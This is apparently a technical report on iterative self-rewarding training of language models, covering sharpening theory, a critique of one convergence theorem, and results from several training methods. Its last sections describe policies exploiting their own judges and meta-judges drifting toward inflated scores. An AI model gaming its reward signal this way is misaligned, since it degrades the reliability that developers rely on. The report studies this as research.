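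Keeping the original model as the reference can stop this. If the policy is proportional to $\pi_0$ raised to the power $a_t$, the next round raises $\pi_0$ to the power $a_{t+1} = 1 + a_t/\beta$. For $\beta$ above 1, the power converges to $\beta/(\beta - 1)$, so with $\beta = 2$ the policy never gets sharper than the squares of the original probabilities. For $\beta$ of 1 or less, the power grows without limit.

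An "answer" here is a complete piece of text, so the most probable conclusion can lose if its probability is split among several wordings. Suppose a model reaches the correct result in three different wordings with probability 0.2 each, and a wrong result in one wording with probability 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the total probability of the correct result falls from 60% to 43% after one round and 16% after two.

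### When sharpening improves accuracy

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this process sharpening and defines it as any procedure that shifts a model towards answers that the model itself rewards highly. Training on a model's own outputs can't add information the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

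Even greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then picks one of two endings with equal probability. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "B" and always continues the same way. The "B" answer is the most likely, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each "A" answer, but greedy decoding starts with "A". After two rounds with $\beta = 1$, the "B" answer has probability 0.61 and greedy decoding finds it. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer once that answer's probability exceeds one half.

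Sharpening raises accuracy if the most likely answer is usually correct. Suppose that every prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the correct one is either the most likely or the second most likely:

| | Correct answer leads on 60% of prompts | Correct answer leads on 30% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before sharpening | 42% | 36% |
| Accuracy after complete sharpening | 60% | 30% |
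| At least one correct answer in ten samples, before | 99% | 98% |
| At least one correct answer in ten samples, after | 60% | 30% |

Both models lose some correct answers that they could previously produce. In the left column, single-answer accuracy still rises because greater consistency on other prompts outweighs this loss.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea without training, by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried. It also beat greedy decoding for each model on at least one task, but not on all tasks. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its confidence to be informative or because the most likely answers were short and left out useful reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Dividing the log-probability by length,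 or taking a majority vote on the final answer, generally brought larger gains.

They also fine-tuned models on the selected answers, but only for four combinations of model and dataset that had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding, Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K, and Mistral 7B's rose by 9% on MATH. These are relative gains at the best checkpoint of each run, and each model went through only one cycle of selection and training. The results show that training can make a sharper model more accurate, but not that further rounds would continue to help.

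He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, followed individual problems for longer. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 epochs, rewarding a high average log-probability per token. On 22 of them, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On two others the answer changed from wrong to correct, and on one it changed from correct to wrong.

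The exact formula treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the network's weights. When He and colleagues trained on problems where the highest-reward answer was usually wrong, the model still began to answer two other problems correctly. Sharpening apparently carried over to problems where its confidence better predicted correctness.

Shared weights can also do harm. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studied models trained to agree with their own majority vote and found that they collapsed only when trained on many problems. In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems sharpens at a rate proportional to $1/N$, while a change shared by all of them grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With enough problems, the shared change outpaces the sharpening. Doubling the coupling strength between problems cuts the number needed for collapse to about a quarter, but models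 that start out confident don't collapse. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

### Majority votes and exploration

A majority vote avoids the problem of different wordings. The model samples several solutions, and each one earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common in the group and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of that answer, an exact round gives

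$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{new}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. He et al. prove that the model converges to its initial majority answer if the same answer wins every vote. The relative probabilities of different solutions that reach this answer don't change.

In their experiments on a large set of mathematics problems, training by voting at first worked as well as training on the correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the model kept agreeing with itself more. Changing the settings could delay the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise warns that optimising for confidence can make it less and less correlated with correctness, even where the two were correlated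 at the start.

One possible remedy is to encourage exploration so that less likely answers don't disappear. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a reward for agreeing with another sample, combined with a pull of strength $\omega$ towards giving all $n$ answers equal probability. If $\omega$ is below $1/n$, almost every starting policy converges to one dominated by its initially most likely answer. If $\omega$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, every policy ends up giving all answers the same probability.

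With ten answers, these thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the result depends on the starting point. Suppose $\omega = 0.2$ and one answer leads while the other nine are equally likely. If the leading answer's probability starts above 23.5%, it grows to about 76%. Otherwise, its lead disappears.

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration of this kind, which treats all answers alike, never changes their order. It can preserve a correct minority answer so that a separate checker could still find it, but it can't make that answer the majority. In their test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts but less likely to solve it on a single attempt.

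### How much data one round needs

So far the rounds have been exact, but a real algorithm sees only a sample of prompts and answers. To find the most likely answer, it usually has to sample it at least once. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the starting model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. An algorithm would need about 300 samples per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

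For some sets of possible models, any sampling algorithm needs at least about

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, to give the starting model's top answer a probability above one half on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that the algorithm has to choose from. Fine-tuning on the most likely of many samples nearly matches this lower bound when a fixed level of confidence is enough.

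A DPO-style version needs only two sampled answers per prompt, but more prompts. It uses a squared loss to fit the difference between the answers' implicit rewards to the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If those log-probabilities are −40 and −42, the target difference is 2. With $\beta = 1$, an exact fit widens the gap between the answers' log-probabilities from 2 to 4.

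This version is unreliable when the leading answers are nearly tied. If the top two have probabilities of 0.300 and 0.297, their rewards differ by only 0.01, so small estimation errors can reverse their order. The amount of data required by Huang and colleagues' guarantee therefore grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the leading answer's advantage over the next one. Selecting the best of many samples doesn't have this problem, because it compares the log-probabilities directly.

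The lower bound applies in the worst case, but Huang and colleagues show that deliberate exploration removes the dependence on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ for models whose log-probabilities are linear in a known set of features. The improvement can be exponential in the number of features.

### A guarantee for many rounds

Fu and colleagues extend this analysis to repeated rounds. Each round samples $n$ pairs from the current policy and minimises the same squared loss, with that policy as the reference. The KL penalty in their stated objective has a coefficient of $1/\beta$, but their loss and proof use $\beta$ as the coefficient, as this report does.

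Their central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the most likely answer under the current policy. At the start of training it equals Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. A value of 1 means complete certainty on every prompt. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, it falls from 2 to 1.52, 1.16 and 1.02. For long answers it can be enormous. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, the whole answer's probability is about 0.000027, and $\kappa$ is about 38,000.

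Fu and colleagues argue that a single round is unreliable when $\kappa_0$ is large. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for some hard problem, whatever algorithm produces the new model $\pi_1$,

$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x) \mid x) \le \tfrac12\right] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

As worded, this can't be true of every algorithm. An algorithm could pick any answer to each prompt and give it a probability of one. That answer would then be the new model's top answer, and the left-hand side would be zero. Huang and colleagues' lower bound avoids this by requiring the new model to give high probability to the *starting* model's top answer, which the algorithm has to find by sampling.

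For $T$ rounds, Fu and colleagues introduce two constants. The minimum confidence $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy from round 0 to round $T$ gives to its own top answer on any prompt. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its nearest competitor. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own top answer a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less. If $\beta$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, their Theorem 5.3 states that with high probability

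$$F_T \lesssim \frac{u + v_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad u = c^{-1/2}, \qquad v_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The term $v_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, first by making it internally consistent and then by allowing it to learn efficiently from more data. They present this as the reason self-rewarding works.

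$F_T$ measures how confident the model is in its top answer, not whether that answer is right. A model that answers "Yes" to everything with complete certainty has a failure rate of zero and the best possible condition number. The bound includes no human preferences, correct answers or other outside standard, so it can't show that the model becomes better aligned or more accurate without the further assumption that the model's top answers are usually good.

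### Whether the bound shows that rounds help

The theorem doesn't establish the benefit of repeated rounds even for confidence. Fu and colleagues don't mention the problem, but it follows directly from their definition of $c$. Because $c$ is a minimum that includes round 0, the starting model's top answer has a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. Therefore

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right] \le \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sqrt{\kappa_0} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

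The decaying term is never larger than the one that remains, even after one round. Removing it would therefore at most halve the bound, and the theorem states the bound only up to constant factors of that size.

The most favourable case for the theorem is a starting model that is equally unsure on every prompt. With $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the sum $u + v_T$ is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Extra rounds matter even less if the starting model is unsure on only a few prompts. For example, if its top answer has a probability of 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 0.001 on the rest, $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is about 3.5 while $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 31.6.

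The constant term also depends on the starting model, because $c$ can't exceed that model's confidence on its least certain prompt. Since $c$ is a minimum over all the rounds run, adding rounds can lower $c$ and raise the constant term, but never the reverse.

Corollary 5.7 has the same problem. It states that the effect of the starting model becomes negligible once

$$T \gtrsim \frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1 + \sqrt{nc})}.$$

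Since $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, its logarithm is zero or negative. The condition therefore holds before training begins, however poor the starting model is.

The proof relies on a contraction argument, which is meant to show that the condition number falls quickly from a high starting value to a stable one. It derives a recursion of the form

$$\kappa_t \le 1 + \frac{1}{c} + K\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}},$$

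where $K$ becomes small when $n$ is large. Repeating the right-hand side leads to a fixed point $U$, and the distance from $U$ shrinks by a constant factor each time. But $U$ is at least $1 + 1/c$, while $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the sequence starts below the fixed point and the upper bound rises towards it. With $c = 0.01$, $K = 1$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, the bound goes from 100 to 111 and then 111.5. The definition of $c$ already guarantees that $\kappa_t$ never exceeds 100.

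The lemma behind the recursion also assumes that every possible answer has a probability of at least $c$, which sharpening would soon violate. The proof needs this bound only for the top answer, so the flaw is easy to repair. The comparison between $\kappa_0$ and $1/c$ holds either way.

The exact formula shows that repeated rounds increase confidence, but at the theorem's settings, most of the increase comes from the first round. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\beta$ is at most about 0.01, so one exact update raises probabilities to a power of at least about 101. An answer that started out 95% as likely as the most likely answer ends up less than 1% as likely. Later rounds might still correct errors due to limited data, but proving this would require a different argument from the theorem's.

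Fu and colleagues also apply their result to policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$, where the length of $\theta$ is at most $B$. An exact round multiplies $\theta$ by $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, three rounds make $\theta$ about a million times as long. The proof assumes that the set of allowed policies contains the exact solution of every round, so $B$ has to grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The bound for this case contains a power of $\log B$, so it gets worse as rounds are added.

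### How a prompted judge changes the limit

In the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, the reward is a score that the model writes after reading an answer and a list of criteria. An unlikely answer can score highly, and a likely one can score badly. Let $s_t(x,y)$ be the judge's score in round $t$. If each round fits the score differences exactly and uses the previous policy as its reference, then

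$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_t(x,y)\right).$$

Suppose answers A, B and C again start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. The scores differ by the same amounts as the rewards in the earlier three-answer example, so with $\beta = 1$ the least likely answer, C, becomes the most likely after one round. The log-probability reward could never cause this reversal. If A and C both score 5 in every round, their equal scores preserve their original ratio, and they end up at 0.71 and 0.29.

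With this reward, the loop can correct the model's usual answer if the judge gives a better one a higher score, but it can also replace a good answer with a worse one that scores higher. When the scores change from round to round, the formula adds them up, so the result depends on how the judge's scoring changes. Yuan and colleagues trained on chosen–rejected labels rather than score differences, so their model may not follow this formula closely.

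Huang and colleagues point out that a judge's score fits their general definition of sharpening, but their theorems cover only log-probability, and they didn't test a judge. Fu and colleagues also use log-probability, which they justify as a stand-in for the model's own assessment of quality. Neither group's theorems apply to the prompted judge that made self-rewarding training well known.

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory closer to that case. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's preferences between answers supply the training labels. Young hypothesises that pretraining encodes human values as directions in the model's internal representations, and that a constitution, a prompt containing principles, brings them out when the model judges. In the linear version of the theory, the constitution acts as a projection that selects the value-related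 directions. This could explain how a model's judgements contain useful information that its ordinary answers don't show, provided the model has learned those values and the prompt selects the right ones.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun et al., 2026) describes self-improvement in terms of the difference between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions. Fitting the paper's equations to a training run lets developers estimate the level at which improvement will stop. Sun et al. also find that a limited amount of outside data has about the same effect on final performance no matter when developers add it.

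An outside checker changes the limit more fundamentally, because the reward no longer depends on the model's confidence. A confidently wrong answer gets no reward, whereas under the log-probability reward it would get the most. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* analyses rounds of fine-tuning on answers that have passed such a check. As the model improves, more of its answers pass, so each round has more training data. If 20% of 1,000 samples are correct, the next round has 200 training examples, and if accuracy then rises to 50%, the round after that has 500. The additional data supports further improvement, but the gains eventually level off.

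## How self-rewarding rounds go wrong, and the corrections tried

The gains from self-rewarding rounds tend to shrink and sometimes reverse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 8B model on labels it produced when prompted to judge its own responses. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 20.3% after the first round and 21.8% after the second, then fell to 16.9% after the third, lower than before the training began.

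In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the self-rewarding loop for five rounds and tested accuracy on GSM8K and four sets of science and common-sense questions. They used the implicit reward to label the preference pairs because they considered their models too small to judge answers reliably from a prompt. Average accuracy peaked at 81.0% after the first round and fell to 68.6% by the fifth.

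Other runs kept improving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both used ordinary self-rewarding as a baseline, and its length-adjusted win rate rose in each of four rounds. These are the results without any of the corrections described below, except that the Meta-Rewarding baseline includes length control:

| Baseline run | Labels | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
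|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (Chen and colleagues) | Judge | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | – | – |
| Zephyr 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (Chen and colleagues) | Judge | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (Meta-Rewarding) | Judge | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (Temporal Self-Rewarding) | Judge | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 | – |
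| Llama 3, five question sets (CREAM) | Implicit reward | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2, five question sets (CREAM) | Implicit reward | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – | – |

These runs also differed in their supply of prompts. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed to the drop. The CREAM experiments used about 9,600 of their 21,000 prompts in each round, so five rounds must have reused many of them. The two runs that improved throughout had enough prompts for a new set in each round. But reusing prompts can't explain why Llama 2 got worse in its first round.

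Label quality matters too, especially for weaker models. When the CREAM paper replaced the model's own labels with ones from an outside reward model and the tests' answer keys, Llama 2 reached 58.9% and then 59.4%. Llama 3 reached 83.1% but then slipped to 82.1%, so better labels don't always prevent a decline.

### Labelling with the implicit reward

Chen and colleagues suspected that a judge's scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good. Their method, DICE, replaces the judge with the implicit reward that any DPO-trained model already provides. This reward is continuous, so exact ties are rare.

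The starting models had been through DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, the current model $\pi_{t-1}$ writes 16 answers to every prompt, and DICE scores them with

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

where $\pi_{t-2}$ is the model from one stage earlier and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. In the first round, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference model from the original DPO training. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and DPO then trains the current model with its own starting weights as the reference.

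The length penalty is essential because, without it, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. DICE searches for the value of $\alpha$ that brings this average difference closest to zero. For Zephyr, that value was 0.023. One round of training on only the new pairs raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate from 12.7% to 13.3% without the penalty and to 18.9% with it. Doubling the penalty made answers very short and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

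DICE also mixes in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs so that the model doesn't rely entirely on its own labels. This helped less, with the best mixture raising the win rate from 18.9% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 26.9% to 27.6% for Llama.

DICE improved on the prompted judge but didn't prevent the third-round drop. The Llama model scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 20.6% over three rounds, and Zephyr scored 19.0%, 20.7% and 14.0%.

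The exact solution suggests why the gains might run out. Suppose the original DPO training produced $\pi_0 \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ for some reward $r$. Leaving out the length penalty and fitting the implicit rewards exactly, the next two rounds give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \, \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \, \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{3r/\beta}.$$

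Each round repeats the change that the original training made. If the rounds were exact, two rounds of DICE would give the same policy as training once on the original reward with a third of the $\beta$, so they would amplify the whole reward, including any errors in it. Real rounds aren't exact, and their gains also depend on whether the implicit reward is still accurate for answers unlike those in UltraFeedback.

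On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. Swamy and colleagues found the opposite for summaries, so neither is always the better labeller.

### Training the judge as well

The DPO rounds in ordinary self-rewarding don't directly train the model to judge, so its judgements may not keep up with its answers. Meta-Rewarding adds pairs of judgements, which the model also labels itself:

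1. The model writes 7 answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times.
2. For each prompt, it takes the answer whose scores vary most.
3. Acting as a "meta-judge", the same model compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
4. These comparisons give each judgement an Elo rating, as in chess, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements form a DPO pair.

To limit length, the method treats close scores as equal. If the scores for a prompt range from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.4 of that range, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores 3.8 or less.

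After four rounds, Meta-Rewarding reached a length-adjusted win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same kind of length control. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding scored 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding scored 27.3%, each give or take about two points.

It is less clear that a better judge caused this improvement. The researchers measured how often each model's judgements agreed with GPT-4's, first on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled and then on the answers that the model itself rated best and worst:

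| Agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's pairs, self-rewarding | 51.5 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4's pairs, Meta-Rewarding | 51.5 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Own best and worst, self-rewarding | 61.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Own best and worst, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

In the lower two rows, which are closer to how the loop makes its labels, Meta-Rewarding was ahead in the first three rounds but level by the fourth. The GPT-4 test had only 170 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The better labels in the middle rounds may have been enough to improve the final model, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

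The meta-judge also developed biases. When two judgements gave different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The meta-judge also became more likely to pick whichever judgement came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they blame this position bias for the lack of further improvement in the third.

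Meta-Rewarding therefore moves the original problem from the answers to the judgements. An unchecked model now labels the judgements, and its errors carry over into the judge.

A stronger outside judge avoids this, but the loop is then no longer self-rewarding. When Wang and colleagues had a separate 6-billion-parameter judge score the answers in their Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, the results were about as good as with self-judging. A 13-billion-parameter judge gave clearly better results.

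### Labels that overstate small differences

Ordinary self-rewarding labels a near-tie between two responses the same way as a clear preference. CREAM (consistency-regularised self-rewarding language model) is meant to reduce the resulting damage by checking whether the ranking of responses stays the same from one round to the next.

In each round, CREAM ranks five answers per prompt twice, once by the current model's implicit reward and once by the previous model's. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. If the order matches for eight of the ten pairs, $C$ is 0.8. CREAM then trains with the soft-label loss, using $C$ as the probability that the chosen answer is better. When $C$ is 0.92, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.4, so it no longer keeps falling as the margin grows.

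CREAM largely prevented the collapse. Llama 3's accuracy on the five question sets was 81.7%, 83.4%, 83.7%, 83.1% and 82.7% over five rounds, while the baseline ended at 68.6%. Llama 2 finished its second round at 50.5%, compared with 40.1% for the baseline. CREAM does more than slow training down, since giving the DPO loss a quarter of its usual weight brought Llama 3 to only 81.3% after two rounds, below the 83.4% it reached with CREAM.

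However, the published algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts and applies the result to every pair in the round, so an obvious preference gets the same soft label as a near-tie. The researchers also tried setting the rate by hand, with values from 0.1 to 0.9, and reached 81.3% accuracy in the second round. CREAM's rate in that round was 0.92, barely outside this range, yet its accuracy was two points higher. The advantage may come from using a different rate in the first round, or partly from chance.

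For the first round, the paper gives two average consistency rates for the same pair of models, 0.39 and 0.73. Any rate below one half reverses the preference, so if 0.39 is the rate used in training, the best margin is about −0.45 and the loss pushes the model towards the answers it ranked lowest. Wang and colleagues call this rate acceptable. Accuracy rose in that round both with CREAM and with ordinary labels, so if the lower figure is right, the direction of the labels can't have mattered much.

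Agreement between rounds also isn't evidence of accuracy, because each model learns from the previous one's rankings and can share its mistakes. CREAM's models put no more than 70% of test pairs in the right order, even though their rankings agreed with each other far more often. Comparing rankings with those of an outside reward model instead of the previous model raised Llama 2's first-round accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made no real difference for Llama 3.

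*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains two signals from a single model, the prompted judge and the implicit reward, to agree, and then keeps only the pairs on which they do. This could catch errors specific to one signal, but not errors they share.

Voting among the model's own samples is a more direct check when answers are short enough to compare. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) labels solutions to mathematics problems by how many samples reach the same final answer. After two rounds, the model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH with greedy decoding was within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved by training with the correct answers.

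This worked because the share of votes correlated strongly with correctness, at about 0.8. On MATH, only about a quarter of the original problems produced a clear majority, so the researchers had the model write new problems to make up the shortfall. Two rounds are too few to show whether the method avoids the decline that He and colleagues found when they trained on majority votes for much longer.

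### Pairs that grow alike

As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. In their work on Temporal Self-Rewarding, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the chosen and rejected answers from each round of ordinary self-rewarding. Over four rounds, the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the answers' hidden states became more similar.

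They argue that this makes the training signal vanish. The DPO gradient contains the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and under their assumptions

$$\big\| \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\| \le K\, \| h_w - h_l \|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden representations of the two answers and $K$ depends on the pair. If the representations become identical, the gradient disappears.

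The direction of the effect is plausible, but the proof assumes that every possible vector corresponds to exactly one text, which is impossible because texts are discrete and vectors are continuous. A smaller gradient also needn't stop training, since optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel changes in its overall size. The baseline's win rate rose in every round while the gap was shrinking. Similar answers probably do more harm through noisier labels and likelihood displacement than through a vanishing gradient.

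Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap by taking the two answers from different generations of the model. In each round:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
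4. If the current model scores one of these higher than the chosen answer, it replaces that answer. DPO then trains the current model again on the updated pairs.

Each round includes two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The training cost is similar, but the new method needs answers from up to three models. These are the best length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

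| Starting model | Fine-tuned only | Self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | 8.7 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama 70B | 20.0 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.5 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

The original model's rejected answers account for most of the improvement. Without the future model, four rounds on Llama 8B reached an adjusted win rate of 25.7%. The unadjusted win rate was 29.1%, compared with 29.4% for the full method and 19.7% for the baseline.

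This supports the idea that a large difference in quality between two answers can matter more than both being fresh. Using the original model's answers may also become less helpful with each round, because the current model stops making the original's mistakes and pairs that correct those mistakes don't address new ones.

Using two generations of the model also makes self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, a potential problem. In the ordinary loop, the current model writes every candidate, so an equal bonus for all of them would cancel out. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, that bonus would put the original model's answers at a disadvantage, and the judge could reject them for their style instead of their quality.

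### Judging mathematics one step at a time

A single score for a long solution can hide a mistake in the middle, and it doesn't show the model where it went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human assessments only 32% of the time, while its comparisons of two possible next steps agreed 88% of the time. The second task involves a single step and asks for a comparison instead of a score, so the figures don't show which change helped more.

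In this method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution continues from the chosen step. If all six win equally often, the model goes back and redoes the previous step. Training uses the normal DPO loss, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt and the chosen and rejected steps as the two answers.

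Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Math models for three rounds and compared this with scoring whole answers. The table gives the 72B model's accuracy before and after the rounds:

| Test | Whole answers, before | After | Single steps, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| MATH | 76.4 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 67.3 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 68.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8 | 44.0 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
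| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 60.6 |

The averages exaggerate the difference. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC has 40, and about four fifths of the step-based method's average gain comes from solving three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. The method gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on the other four tests. The 7B model provides better evidence, since its MATH score rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step-based training, compared with 69.0% to 70.2% with whole-answer scores.

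The models' judging accuracy barely changed over the three rounds. The 72B model picked the better of two steps 95.6% of the time both before and after, and the 7B model's accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.2%. Most of this skill came from outside the self-rewarding rounds. To make the roughly 4,000 judging examples, the researchers trained a separate reward model on a large dataset of labelled reasoning steps and had OpenAI's o1 write the judgements. They kept only the examples on which the reward model and o1 agreed, and the test used labels from the same source.

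The solutions also came to have fewer but longer steps. On MATH, the 72B model's average fell from 8.4 steps before the rounds to 5.5 afterwards, but each step became about 58% longer, so the total length hardly changed. The model may have learned to put more useful work into each step, or simply that longer steps win comparisons.

### When the policy exploits its judge

The highest-scoring answer tends to be overrated. Suppose several answers are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of half a point. The highest of four scores will be about 0.5 points too high on average, and the highest of 16 about 0.9. Random errors partly cancel across prompts, but a consistent error builds up over rounds. If the judge overrates one style by 0.1 in every round and $\beta$ is 0.1, three rounds of exact optimisation, each using the previous round's model as the reference, make that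 style about 20 times as likely relative to an equally good alternative.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a related feedback loop in a form of RLHF where developers retrain a separate reward model on the policy's latest answers, and the policy learns by policy gradient. The policy therefore affects its own future reward, because its answers become training data for the next reward model.

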